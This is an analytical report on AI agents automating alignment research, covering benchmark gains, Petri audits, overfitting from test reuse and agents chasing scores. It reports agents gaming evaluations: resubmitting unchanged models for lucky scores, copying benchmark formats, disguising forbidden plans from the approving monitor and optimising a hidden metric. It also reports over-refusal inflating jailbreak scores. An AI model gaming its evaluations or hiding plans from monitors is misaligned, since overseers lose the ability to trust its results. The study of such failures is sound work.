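| Jailbreaks | 67% | StrongREJECT | Phi 3.8B → Olmo 7B |
| Social bias | 60% | Two-person scenes with new occupations | Olmo 7B → Phi 14B |
| Privacy violation | 57% | The European data-protection part of a benchmark also used in development | Phi 3.8B → Phi 14B |
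| Power seeking | 41% | Unseen games from a benchmark also used in development | Llama 3B → Phi 14B |
| Hallucination | 40% | SummEdits, which tests whether summaries match their sources | Llama 3B → Llama 8B |
| Concealing uncertainty | 39% | Science questions | Olmo 7B → Phi 14B |
| Sycophancy | 26% | SYCON-Bench, with several turns of pushback | Qwen 2B → Qwen 4B |

The held-out tests vary in strength. For power seeking and privacy violation, the researchers split one benchmark and held out part of it. Testing on new games from the same collection guards against memorising particular games, but a shortcut that exploits how the creators wrote or labelled the games would still work on the new ones. The harder programming questions in the April study had the same weakness. Success on DeceptionBench and InjecAgent is stronger evidence of a real improvement because both are separate datasets,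 and InjecAgent also changes the task format.

The researchers reran each method's program on a model 1.8 to 4.7 times the size of the original, and the gains persisted. For jailbreaks, social bias, power seeking and concealing uncertainty, the larger model came from another family. These four results are the study's best evidence that the methods don't depend on a quirk of one model. The power-seeking test had the largest increase in size, 4.7-fold, from Llama to Phi. The other six tests stayed within a family, and three of them went from Qwen 2B to Qwen 4B. No model in this part of the study had more than 14 billion parameters.

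### Audits with Petri

The researchers also measured the failures with Petri, an open-source tool for behavioural audits. An auditor model converses with the target model to bring out bad behaviour, and a judge model grades the transcript. Claude Sonnet 4.6 filled both roles. The auditor received a description of the failure and an instruction to invent a new scenario, such as a role-play that disguises a harmful request. The judge scored the worst behaviour anywhere in the conversation from 1 (safest) to 10. For jailbreaks, a clear refusal scores 1 and concrete help with the harmful request scores 8 or more.

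The audits lasted one, three or five turns. Chen and colleagues report that the selected methods beat the untrained model for almost every combination of failure and audit length, and that the larger models gave similar results. These results are stronger evidence than the held-out scores, because nobody had used Petri to choose between these methods.

The size of the improvement varied much more in the audits than on the benchmarks. In development, the methods for deception and prompt injection had closed 82% and 79% of the headroom. In three-turn audits, the deception score fell only from 7.5 to 5.7, while the prompt-injection score fell from 8.7 to 2.1. Those drops cover 28% and 86% of the distance to a perfect score of 1. The percentages are rough because the steps on a judge's scale may not be equal, but the difference is too large to be due to rounding.

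The design of the deception method may explain part of the contrast. The method records the target model's answers to neutral questions, then trains the model to give the same answers when the prompt adds pressure, such as the offer of a tip for saying what the user wants to hear. Other training examples contain a false statement, such as a wrong capital city, and teach the model to correct it before continuing. A matching set uses the same wording with true statements, so the model can't succeed by contradicting everything. The mechanism is plausible and the control is sensible, but the AAR knew that the method would be scored on MASK, and it built its data around plain questions, text to continue and false premises, which are close to the forms that MASK uses. An auditor who invents new scenarios will often use other forms.

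In another experiment, the researchers repeated the search for fixes to two of the failures, this time allowing only methods that an AI judge rated as surprising. On sycophancy, the filtered search reached 34% of the headroom and the ordinary search 23%, but the filtered search's winning method did worse in the audits and barely improved on the untrained model. On power seeking, both searches reached 41%, but the filtered winner was far safer in the audits. Although two such runs are little evidence about the value of novelty, they show that a method can score higher on a benchmark and still produce worse behaviour in an audit.

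### Teams with only one benchmark

To find out whether the combination of benchmarks mattered, the researchers gave one prompt-injection team a single benchmark to work on, Open Prompt Injection. They then tested the team's best method on the rest of the suite:

| Benchmark | Used in development? | Headroom closed |
|---|---|---|
| Open Prompt Injection | Yes | 70.9% |
| Tensor Trust, extraction | No | −11.9% |
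| Tensor Trust, hijacking | No | 2.0% |
| InjecAgent | No | 69.4% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that the method is specific to surface features of one benchmark. Their text discusses only the two Tensor Trust results, and the InjecAgent figure appears only in the chart. InjecAgent was the main study's held-out benchmark for prompt injection. If the researchers had developed this method on one benchmark and checked it only on InjecAgent, it would have passed easily. The failure would have shown in the geometric mean, because the negative result on extraction reduces the combined score to zero.

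The InjecAgent result also casts doubt on their explanation. InjecAgent puts the model in a setting with tools, so a method that only fit surface features of Open Prompt Injection should have failed there too. The method may instead be a genuine improvement against hidden instructions but useless against direct attacks. In Open Prompt Injection and InjecAgent, the attacker hides an instruction in material that the model is processing. In Tensor Trust, players attack a model's defences directly, to take over its reply or extract a secret. Testing the method on one more benchmark of each kind would help show which explanation is right.

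The researchers repeated the experiment with jailbreaks on a larger scale. Three teams of eight AARs worked on the same model, Phi-4-mini, but each team saw scores from a different benchmark (HarmBench, JailbreakBench or StrongREJECT). Together they proposed 1,188 methods and trained and scored 453, of which 405 passed the capability and refusal checks. The agents easily raised the score they could see. The median AAR's best method closed 69.3% of the headroom on HarmBench, 24.2% on JailbreakBench and 79.2% on StrongREJECT.

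Almost none of this carried over. The researchers tested each team's winner on three refusal benchmarks that the team had not used, and the average change for every team was within 0.03 of zero on a scale from 0 to 1. Each winner's score rose on one of these benchmarks and fell on the other two, so a single held-out benchmark picked at random would have had a one-in-three chance of showing an improvement.

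The methods in the main study are better supported than these, since each had to improve scores on several benchmarks to reach the top of a leaderboard, and the audits mostly supported the result. But their success on one held-out benchmark is weaker evidence than it first appears. Testing on two or three unseen benchmarks and reporting each result separately would have been much more informative and required little extra compute.

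### Refusing more

Part of the gain on a single jailbreak benchmark came from models that refused too much. Methods failed a separate check if they made the model refuse too many harmless requests. On HarmBench, the methods that failed closed 80.1% of the headroom, compared with 28.6% for those that passed. On StrongREJECT, the figures were 95.2% and 43.1%. The worst model complied with only 6% of harmless requests, while the check required at least 58%.

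The same trade-off appeared in two week-long runs on much larger models, GLM-4-32B and Qwen2.5-72B. In each run, twelve AARs tried to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour at once, and this time Petri itself supplied the score. Chen and colleagues changed the formula, because with ten dimensions a single one left at its starting level would have wiped out the whole result:

score = (number of dimensions improved / 10) × geometric mean of headroom closed on those dimensions

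They also rejected any model that refused harmless requests measurably more than the untrained one, showed more signs of knowing it was being tested, became incoherent, or got significantly worse on one of the ten dimensions. On the 32-billion-parameter model, the best method that passed every check scored 21.6%. The best rejected method scored 48.0% and did better on nine of the ten dimensions, but it refused too many harmless requests. Over-refusal played a part in 69 of the 73 rejections in that run, and in 84 of the 90 on the larger model.

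The two winners only just passed the over-refusal check. The judge rated over-refusal from 1 to 10, and a method passed if the lower end of its confidence interval was no higher than a limit taken from the untrained model. For GLM-4-32B, the limit was 1.024 and the winner's interval ran from 1.024 to 1.071. For Qwen2.5-72B, the limit was 1.005 and the winner's interval began at 1.004. Both best estimates are above the limit, though by very little on a ten-point scale. A search over hundreds of methods will tend to find winners that use up whatever allowance a check makes for noise. This may also explain why the IFEval drops in the main study were just short of the size that would have led to rejection.

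### Better scores without better audits

The researchers audited only the selected method for most failures, which leaves open whether climbing the leaderboard makes a model steadily safer. For deception and prompt injection they went further and audited methods from four points on the leaderboard, with 100 three-turn conversations for each:

| Failure | Untrained model | 1st percentile | 10th percentile | Middle | Winner |
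|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 7.5 | 8.1 | 7.0 | 5.4 | 5.7 |
| Prompt injection | 8.7 | 7.8 | 5.6 | 2.5 | 2.1 |

Lower scores are safer. For prompt injection, a method from the middle of the leaderboard improved the score by 6.2 points, compared with 6.6 for the winner. For deception, the winner did no better than the middle method. The lowest-ranked deception method had a slightly positive benchmark score but left the model worse than no training would have.

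Chen and colleagues offer three explanations for why returns look flat, but have not run the experiments that would distinguish them. Once a method satisfies the benchmarks, further gains may no longer correspond to anything an audit measures. A target model with two billion parameters and half an hour of training may be able to learn only so much safe behaviour. Or returns may be steady on a logarithmic scale and only look flat on a linear one.

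A limit in the model is plausible for prompt injection, where 2.1 is already close to the best possible score. For deception, 5.7 leaves a lot of room for improvement, so the limit would have to be in what the small Gemma model can learn. Running the same four methods on the nine-billion-parameter Gemma model would test this. If the winner then did better than the middle method, the small model was probably limiting it.

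The selection effect would produce the same flattening, because lucky scores don't carry over to an audit. On average, the runs reached about 80% of their final score in the first quarter of the search, and the methods grew more complex as the runs went on. Whatever caused the flattening, if other failures follow the same curve, much of the search after the first quarter improved the benchmark score without making the model behave better.

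### Training objective or training data

A training method has an objective, which defines what the model learns to do with each example, and a set of data. An ablation on sycophancy tried to find out which of them produces the gain. The researchers repeated the search on Qwen3.5-2B with restrictions on what the agents could use:

| What the agents could use | Best headroom closed |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning on data of any kind | 4.5% |
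| Supervised fine-tuning on unaltered public data | 6.0% |
| Supervised fine-tuning and self-distillation, on data of any kind | 18.7% |
| Anything | 26.4% |

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce example answers. In self-distillation, the model learns to match the probabilities that a frozen copy of itself gives to each possible next word. The copy might see only the question, while the model in training also sees the user's opinion. Allowing data construction made no visible difference, but adding self-distillation raised the best score fourfold. The best unrestricted method also used self-distillation, and it improved the frozen copy by pushing its internal activations away from sycophancy.

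The geometric mean exaggerates these gaps. The sycophancy score combines three benchmarks, one of which uses posts in which people ask whether they behaved badly. On that benchmark, supervised fine-tuning closed only 1.1% of the headroom with free data and 1.5% with public data. If a benchmark has 200 items and the untrained model gets half of them right, 1.1% of the headroom is about one item, and missing that item would have reduced the combined score to zero. An ordinary average of the three benchmarks would be about 13% for fine-tuning with free data and 36% for the unrestricted search. The search would then score a little under three times as high as fine-tuning, compared with almost six times as high under the geometric mean.

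Each condition was also run only once. In an ablation on the same failure, the researchers removed parts of the agents' working environment, such as the forum or internet access, and scores ranged from 17.1% to 29.4%. Chen and colleagues say that scores vary more between repeated runs of the same condition than between these ablation conditions. The gap between 18.7% and 26.4% could easily be chance. The drop to 4.5% or 6.0% is harder to explain by chance.

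A more basic gap in the ablation is that the researchers compared these runs only on the benchmarks that the agents had optimised, and never ran the held-out benchmark or Petri on the restricted winners. The result shows which ingredient raises the score on three benchmarks, but that ingredient might raise it through an exploit. Sycophancy is also the failure for which the search with the novelty filter scored higher on the benchmarks but did worse in the audits. The researchers could have audited the four winning models without running a new search.

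### Cheating and repeated tries

After each run, another monitor read the agents' full transcripts, including their reasoning, and Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed whatever the monitor flagged. Chen and colleagues count 39 of the 1,601 trajectories, or 2.4%, as attempts to cheat. In 26 of them, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model hoping for a better score, which one agent described as "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Ten involved training data that copied a benchmark's format, and in eight an agent tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the monitor that approves methods. Some attempts fall into more than one group. One lucky resubmission reached the top three of its leaderboard, but none of the 39 became a reported method.

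The count covers only what the monitor caught, and the researchers give no estimate of what it missed. Anthropic is "cautiously optimistic" that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because Claude Opus 4.8's reasoning still tends to reveal its plans to cheat. An agent that hid its reasoning would be harder to catch.

Resubmitting the same model is only the most obvious way to try for a lucky score. On sycophancy, 98% of the proposed methods used the same basic technique, and each small variation gave the agents another chance at one. The monitor had no reason to flag these variations, because trying them is ordinary hill-climbing. Excluding the 39 flagged attempts therefore removes very little of the selection effect.

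### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with at least a year of experience in AI safety research, covering seven of the ten failures. Contributors had up to eight hours for each idea. On all seven, the best AAR method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours of search.

The researchers don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the people could not see a score and revise their ideas. That is a severe handicap on this testbed, where an idea scores zero if it leaves one benchmark at its starting level or fails one capability test. An agent can find and fix either fault on its next attempt. On three of the seven failures, no human idea scored above zero.

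Anthropic's headline comparison makes the gap look even wider. For deception, Anthropic reports 85% for Claude and 20% for human researchers, but the 85% averages the best methods from several runs, while the 20% averages all six human ideas, including the weak ones. Anthropic also says that Claude's best method did 20% better than the best human proposal. Since that method closed 82% of the headroom, the best human proposal must have closed about 68%.

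Another experiment suggests that the people mainly lacked the chance to iterate. The researchers started 30 new runs from a human idea and 30 without one, and the two groups reached similar scores. For deception, the best human idea and the best AAR method share a core mechanism: training the model to answer under pressure as it does when asked neutrally. The comparison between people and AARs therefore largely measures the benefit of 150 scored attempts, and part of that benefit is the luck of picking the highest score.

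### An early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8

In the trial closest to real use, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to align a stronger model, an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 could construct training data but not change the training method. In about 60 hours it tried more than 50 solutions, and the best one closed 65% of the gap between the checkpoint and a perfect audit score, compared with 72% for the released Claude Opus 4.8.

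The April and August trials tested different things, so this result is hard to compare with the April method's failure on Claude Sonnet 4, although it looks much better. The April method had to transfer from small models, whereas in August the agent developed its solution on the production model and tried to raise that model's Petri audit score.

That makes the audit weaker evidence than it was in the main study, where Petri independently tested methods that agents had developed on other benchmarks. Here the 65% is the best of more than 50 noisy scores from the same audit that guided the search, so it counts as a development score, like those for the small models. The researchers guarded against two likely exploits by rejecting solutions that made the model refuse more or recognise more often that it was being tested. They report no result for the final model from a separate benchmark or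 a different auditor. The public benchmarks from the main study would have been a natural held-out test, since this run did not use them.

The comparison with 72% is also uneven, because the agent had to reduce ten failures on one audit, while Anthropic's production training has to deal with many others, such as political bias. Claims about efficiency have the same problem, since a training set aimed at ten known targets can be much smaller than one that has to prepare a model for everything else. The winning solution used about 2,400 training examples. Chen and colleagues compare this with the published procedures for Tülu 3, which used about 300,000 preference pairs (125 times as many), and Llama 2-Chat, which used more than 1.4 million (nearly 600 times as many). In its own summary, Anthropic calls the solution roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production procedure, a figure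 that does not appear in the paper. The researchers also did not test whether the gains survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which an early checkpoint would probably still need before release.

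## How far repeated use of one test set inflates results

Choosing the best of several finished methods by test score usually inflates its measured accuracy by a few points. The possible error grows much faster when people or agents use the scores of earlier methods to design new ones. Adaptive data analysis, the branch of statistics that studies this problem, shows that the error can be severe in the worst case. However, researchers who looked for it on well-known benchmarks found little.

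### Why reuse should inflate scores

Suppose a researcher fixes t models in advance and scores them all on a test set of N items. As Arora and Zhang (2021) explain in *Rip van Winkle's Razor*, the largest gap between a measured and a true accuracy grows only as √(log t / N), so the researcher can safely score a huge number of models. If each model may depend on the scores of earlier ones, the gap can grow as √(t / N), and in the worst case the test set is useless once t exceeds N.

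*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack that reaches this faster rate without any knowledge of the subject. The attack takes place in a competition where every item has one of two labels and a leaderboard shows each submission's score.

1. The attacker submits many random lists of labels.
2. The attacker keeps the lists that scored above 50%.
3. For each item, the attacker submits the label that most of the kept lists chose.

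Each kept list agrees with the hidden labels slightly more often than chance, and the majority vote combines these small advantages. On a test with 4,000 items, the best of 1,000 random lists would score about 52.6%. The vote would score about 61%, but its accuracy on new items would still be 50%. Of the 1,001 submissions, only the last one, the vote, would use earlier scores.

Tens of thousands of papers have used the ImageNet benchmark, and its test images have not changed since 2012. In theory, that much reuse could at worst have made its scores nearly meaningless.

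### Rebuilding ImageNet and CIFAR-10

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, checked this by building new test sets for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small images in ten categories. They took new images from the original sources and followed the original labelling instructions. The new sets had 10,000 and 2,000 images. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10, but the ranking of the models hardly changed:

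| Benchmark | Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Rank, original → new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 → 3 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 → 21 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 → 64 |
| ImageNet | Fisher vectors | 35.1% | 24.1% | 65 → 65 |
| CIFAR-10 | PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4% | 95.5% | 1 → 1 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | 93.5% | 85.2% | 23 → 24 |
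| CIFAR-10 | Random features | 85.6% | 73.1% | 31 → 31 |

Recht and colleagues split each drop into three parts: random error in the new sample, overfitting to the old test set, and systematic differences between the old and new images. With 10,000 images, random error is at most about one point. To separate the other two, they compared older models with newer ones. Developers of newer models had more years of test scores to learn from, so overfitting should have made those models lose more accuracy. Instead, each extra point of accuracy on the original test set went with about 1.1 extra points on the new ImageNet set and 1.7 on the new CIFAR-10 set, so the drops tended to be smaller for more accurate models.

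The slope of 1.7 partly reflects how close the best CIFAR-10 models are to 100%. The top model's error rate nearly tripled, from 1.6% to 4.5%, while the random-features model's did not quite double. The slopes are therefore good evidence that progress on the old test set was real, but weaker evidence that better models handle unfamiliar images better.

The remaining explanation is that the new images were harder. To build ImageNet, paid workers looked at photographs and selected those that showed a given object. Recht and colleagues made three versions of their new test set from the same pool of correctly labelled photographs, varying only how many workers had to select a photograph. Compared with the original test set, average accuracy was 11.8 points lower on the version closest to the original selection rate, 3.2 points lower on a stricter version, and 2.1 points higher on the photographs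 that most workers had selected. This small change in how the data were assembled therefore shifted average accuracy by 14 points, about the same as the range across almost all the neural networks in the study.

Recht and colleagues could not rule out overfitting that inflates every model's score by the same amount. Arora and Zhang argue against this by pointing out that models from before the ImageNet test set, which could not have overfitted to it, lost about as much accuracy on the new test set as later models did.

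### 120 Kaggle competitions

Kaggle competitions allow a cleaner comparison, because the old and new items usually come from a random split of one dataset. Entrants see their scores on the public part of the test set during the competition, but the scores on the private part, which decide the winner, stay hidden until the end. Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, compared the two scores in 120 classification competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions.

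"A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning" studied the 34 competitions scored by plain accuracy most closely. In most of these, the average difference between public and private accuracy was within two percentage points of zero and was as likely to be negative as positive. Five competitions had larger gaps. In one, the organisers had not split the data randomly. The other four had very little test data: one had a public test set of 90 items, two had private test sets of 100 and 209 items, and the fourth had about 4,000 recordings from only seven people.

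The best entries did show some overfitting. In one competition with 24,532 submissions, the top tenth had public scores about one point too high. A stricter statistical test also showed more large gaps than chance would produce, particularly among top entries. Roelofs and colleagues conclude that these effects were too small to mislead anyone about which entries were good, and suggest 10,000 test items as a reasonable minimum.

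That recommendation is awkward for alignment research, where benchmarks of about 200 items are common. Kaggle also discourages overfitting by limiting how often people may submit and awarding prizes on the private score. An AAR told only to raise the visible score has no such reason to avoid overfitting.

### The Ladder and other explanations

The similarity of competing models, which Mania and colleagues measured, may explain why overfitting is rare in practice even though it is possible in theory. Blum and Hardt proposed another explanation. Their Ladder is a leaderboard rule that shows a new score only if it beats the previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the previous best. With a margin of one point, the leaderboard can change at most about 100 times, however many submissions arrive. The worst-case error under the Ladder scales as the cube root of log(k)/n, where k is the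 number of submissions and n the number of test items. In their simulation, the random-list attack badly inflated scores on an ordinary leaderboard but barely affected the Ladder.

Blum and Hardt suggest that many researchers already follow this rule without knowing it. Someone who uses the test set only to check whether a new model clearly beats the old one learns very little about individual test items. However, *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports a weakness in the Ladder that leads to severe overfitting on small test sets.

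Arora and Zhang's explanation is that successful models have short descriptions. They imagine a referee who knew everything about machine learning on the day the test set was created but has learned nothing since. If this referee can rebuild a model from a few hundred bits, the model cannot contain much information about the test items. They estimated that ResNet-152 needs between 426 and 1,032 bits, depending on how they counted the text and whether the referee already knew AlexNet. On the ImageNet test, the model's five best guesses did not include the right answer for 4.49% of images. The description lengths imply that the true error rate is at most 7.4% using the shortest description, or 9.5% using the longest.

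### The description-length bound

Human researchers can't forget what they know about a test set, so nobody could run this thought experiment on them. A fresh copy of an AI agent knows only what is in its training and its prompt. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, used this fact to turn the idea into an experiment. Their starting point is an established bound:

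|R̂(h) − R(h)| ≤ √( ln(2|M| / δ) / (2n) )

- h is the trained model.
- R̂(h) is its average loss on the validation set. For a classifier, the loss is the share of wrong answers. The bound requires a loss between 0 and 1.
- R(h) is the true loss, the average over an unlimited supply of new items from the same source.
- M is the set of all messages that could carry information from the validation set to the model, and |M| is the number of such messages. The researchers must fix this set before looking at the validation data.
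- δ is the accepted probability that the bound fails.
- n is the number of validation items, and ln is the natural logarithm.

The proof starts from Hoeffding's inequality. For a single model chosen in advance, the probability that the measured loss is off by more than ε is at most 2·exp(−2nε²). If only |M| messages are possible, then only |M| models can result, whatever strategy the agent follows. The probability that any of them is off by more than ε is therefore at most 2|M|·exp(−2nε²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for ε gives the bound.

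Adaptive search therefore does no harm by itself. The bound depends on how much information passes from the validation set to the model, and two experiments limit that information at different points.

### Reproducing a result from 32 tokens

In the first experiment, an agent running on Claude Opus searches for a good model and sees an ordinary numerical score after each attempt. Whenever it sets a new best score, a second agent compresses the strategy into a prompt of at most 64 or 32 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). A third agent trains its own model using only that prompt and the training data, without seeing the validation set, the first agent's code or the record of the search. The result counts as reproduced if the first agent's validation score is no more than 5% better, in relative terms, than the third's.

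| Dataset | Task | Validation items | Results reproduced from 32 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folktables | Predict from census data who earns over $50,000 | 50,000 | 4 of 4 |
| Gene expression (synthetic) | Classify samples by 20,000 features | 20,000 | 4 of 4 |
| SST-2 | Judge whether a text is positive or negative | 20,000 | 4 of 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | Classify small images | 5,000 | 7 of 8 |
| ImageNet | Classify photographs | 25,000 | 5 of 7 |
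| CIFAR-100 | Train an image generator | 5,000 | 5 of 5 |
| HH-RLHF | Train a reward model | 5,000 | 4 of 4 |
| WikiText-103 | Train a language model | 5 million tokens | 5 of 5 |

The third agent reproduced 38 of 41 results. Prompts this short work because the agent already has background knowledge of the field. One of the longer prompts specifies a standard language model, a learning rate, a batch size and a few other settings, and the agent fills in the rest. On WikiText, performance held up with a 16-token prompt but fell sharply at 8 tokens, when the prompt was too short to include the batch size and two details of the architecture.

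The 5% allowance makes some of these successes easy. As a control, Bertran and colleagues gave the third agent a blank prompt on six of the datasets, and it did about as well as the first agent's opening attempt. On SST-2, it reached 91.1% accuracy on separate test data. The best SST-2 model in the study's other experiment reached 94.3% on the validation set, which is only 3.5% better in relative terms, so an agent that received no information could pass. The Folktables figures (79.2% and 81.9%) are just as close. The gene-expression data is a harder test, since the agent reached 61.8% with the blank prompt and the best model reached 74.9%.

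The formal guarantee is also weak. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are so many possible 32-token prompts that the bound allows an error of about 20 points with 5,000 validation items. Bertran and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is loose, because it treats every string of tokens as equally likely, whereas real prompts use a small technical vocabulary. The bound also applies only to the third agent's model. Successful reproduction is evidence that the original result was sound, but not proof.

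### One bit per submission

The second experiment uses a version of the Ladder that returns only a single bit to the searching agent, indicating whether its latest model beat the previous best. This restriction gives a much tighter guarantee, which covers the searching agent's own models.

Suppose the agent may make 50 submissions, and the search stops after seven improvements. The validation set has 5,000 items and δ is 0.05, which Bertran and colleagues divide equally among the seven improvements. The first submission always counts as an improvement because there is nothing to beat. At that point, the agent has learned nothing from the validation set, so |M| is 1:

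√( ln(2 × 1 / (0.05/7)) / 10,000 ) = √(5.63 / 10,000) ≈ 2.4 points

By the seventh improvement, the agent has learned which six of the other 49 submissions were also improvements. There are 13,983,816 ways to choose six from 49:

√( ln(2 × 13,983,816 / (0.05/7)) / 10,000 ) = √(22.1 / 10,000) ≈ 4.7 points

Fourteen million possible histories only double the margin, because the margin depends on the logarithm of that number. If the agent saw exact scores instead, each reply could take any of 5,001 values, and the margin would be roughly 20 points by the same argument. The size of the test matters more. With 200 items, the margins for one-bit replies would be about 12 and 23.5 points, too wide to separate most alignment methods.

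For accuracies well above 50%, a more precise version of the bound is up to twice as tight. On the five classification datasets, it gave margins of 0.6 to 2.5 points, while the actual differences between validation and separate test data were 0.0 to 1.9 points. On all eight datasets, the agents did as well or slightly better when they saw one bit instead of full scores.

The limit on improvements is important because an agent could still change its answer to one item and learn the correct label from the single bit, as the agents in the April weak-to-strong study did with full scores. With the limit, each success would use up one of the seven improvements and gain only one item in 5,000. The researchers must set both limits before the search begins, because choosing them afterwards to get a narrow margin would invalidate the guarantee.

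### Deliberate overfitting

If short descriptions explain the lack of overfitting, a result that depends on particular validation items should not survive compression. To test this, Bertran and colleagues gave agents the validation examples and the sole objective of maximising the validation score. On some datasets, they also shrank the validation set, to as few as 200 items for CIFAR-10, or added wrong labels that would reward memorisation. The agents soon began training on the validation data.

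Of 102 new best scores, 38 were overfit, meaning the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on separate test data. A fresh agent with a 128-token prompt reproduced none of these 38 scores and 58 of the other 64. Failure to reproduce therefore detected overfitting with 100% sensitivity and 91% specificity.

The perfect sensitivity is partly due to the thresholds. A result counted as overfitted if it beat the test score by more than 10%, and as not reproduced if it beat the new agent's score by more than 5%. An overfitted result would therefore always count as not reproduced if the new agent only matched the test score. The cheating was also blatant, whereas an agent that has absorbed a little information from hundreds of scores might gain only one or two points, far too little to cross either threshold.

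False alarms matter more where overfitting is rare. If 50 of 1,000 results were overfitted, the test would flag all 50 and about 89 sound results, so nearly two-thirds of its alarms would be false. Researchers with a large untouched test set can use that instead. Compression is most useful when they have used up all their data or cannot collect more.

### Noisy scores and tiny samples

Other recent work also suggests that long automated searches can avoid inflating results if the score is reliable. In *Simple Meta-Learning for HPO and CASH Using Performance Representations* (2026), automatic tuning methods ran for 200 iterations, and performance on the validation and test data improved together.

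Earlier studies found that research agents' test performance got worse if they searched for too long, and blamed overfitting. Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026), in *AIRA2*, reproduced the problem on 30 Kaggle competitions and traced it to unreliable scoring. The agents had been measuring their own progress on splits of the data that kept changing, so lucky splits and faulty scoring code could make a poor solution look excellent. When the researchers scored every solution on the same hidden data, the agents' average percentile on the competition leaderboards rose from 71.8 after 24 hours of search to 76.0 after 72 hours. Without the fixed hidden data, it stayed at about 56.

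Hambardzumyan and colleagues also reserved a second hidden set that played no part in the search. Choosing the final solution with this set worked hardly any better than using the data that guided the search, as one would expect if there was little overfitting. They warn that real overfitting may still appear when agents have more compute. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) suggests that the gap between the chosen solution and the best available one depends on how many different validation procedures an agent mixes, rather than on how many solutions it submits. It did not test this idea and had too few runs for firm conclusions.

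In *cua-speedrun*, Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026) report a search that went badly wrong. They study AI agents that operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. Full benchmarks for such agents are expensive, so the researchers wanted a small set of tasks that would predict a model's score on the full set. They gave a coding agent the results of six models on 107 tasks and asked it to develop a method that selects 32 tasks and estimates the full score from them. To score each method, they fitted it on five models, measured its error on the sixth, and repeated this with each model left out in turn. They withheld a seventh model's results throughout.

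Across 34 candidate methods, the validation error on six models fell from 2.43 percentage points to 0.01. The error on the seventh model rose from 3.90 to 4.00, so almost all of the apparent improvement came from exploiting the six models.

The aim was to predict the score of a new model, so the validation set's sample size is six, the number of models, even though testing them on 107 tasks gives 642 results. There are about 10²⁷ ways to choose 32 tasks from 107, and many of those sets will match six known scores almost perfectly by coincidence. Leaving out one model at a time did not prevent this, because the omitted model's error still counted towards the average that the coding agent used to revise its methods. With n = 6 and δ = 0.05, the description-length bound allows an error of about 55 points on a 100-point scale, even for one method fixed in advance.

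The coding agent could also see the six models' results, so its search was closer to Bertran and colleagues' deliberate overfitting than to their ordinary runs. The final check also had a small sample. With only one withheld model, the rise from 3.90 to 4.00 is no evidence that the methods got worse, and another model might have shown some improvement. But a real reduction in error to 0.01 points would probably have been visible even with one model.

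The same way of counting applies to alignment testbeds. The April weak-to-strong study had a sample size of one for judging whether a method works on other models, and more chat comparisons would not have increased it.

### Shortcuts that fit in a sentence

All these guarantees apply only to new items from the same source as the validation set. A dataset shortcut works on those items too, and it can often be described in a few words. The most-common-answer rule that April's agents found in the mathematics data fits easily in 32 tokens. A fresh agent could follow it and reproduce the high score, and a server that returned one bit per submission would report the score as an improvement. "Refuse every request" is even shorter, and an agent following it could reproduce a high refusal score just as easily.

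Compression can expose lucky seeds and leaked labels because a short prompt has no room for trained weights or hundreds of answers. It cannot distinguish a good method from a simple trick that works throughout the dataset. The bound would also no longer apply if the reproducing agent's underlying model saw the validation items during pretraining, since a few words could be enough for it to recall them. Bertran and colleagues cite the poor results with blank and very short prompts as evidence against such recall, but say that only data newer than the model would address the concern more directly.

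Successfully reproducing the score of a method such as EM posterior on Qwen would show that the score did not depend on particular chat comparisons, but would not have predicted the result on Sonnet 4.

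## Research agents that chase the score, and a preregistered repeat

Bounds on test reuse hold whatever an agent is trying to do, but in practice the agent's behaviour determines how close a search comes to the worst case. In 2026, Arcadia Impact's alignment team, the developers of an app for memorising the Quran, and the research group Epoch AI each recorded that behaviour in enough detail to compare the final score with how the agents reached it.

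### Three runs at Arcadia Impact

Arcadia Impact's team gave each task to four to six Claude agents. The agents submitted findings, each with a hypothesis and a result, and could read each other's work. The system scored every submission on a hidden test and posted the score on a leaderboard. A typical run lasted about 16 hours and produced a couple of hundred submissions.

In the first run, the agents had to teach a model bundles of invented concepts, such as a colour, an animal and a shape that belong together, so that the model could fill in whichever was missing. Scores rose steadily, and the researcher in charge, who knew the task well, reported that all the agents had stayed focused. But the logs showed that one agent had stopped its own work to copy a competitor, and another had dismissed the public metric as uninformative and optimised the hidden one directly. A third decided that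 noise accounted for most of the differences between its best methods, then submitted more than ten near-identical configurations in a row. It explained that the leaderboard counted each agent's highest score, and that without the competition it would have stopped much sooner.

Resubmitting the same method raises its best score through a selection effect. The best of ten noisy scores is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the method's true score. Most of the 39 attempts at cheating that Chen and colleagues flagged used this trick. Researchers can remove most of the gain by averaging many runs. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* covers a contest to train an image classifier as fast as possible, where each solution's score is averaged over 200 runs. That cuts the noise by a factor of about 14, so ten resubmissions would gain only about 0.1 of the original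 standard deviation. Few alignment teams can afford to train a language model 200 times per method, but they can retrain the winner with several new seeds and report that average instead of the winning score.

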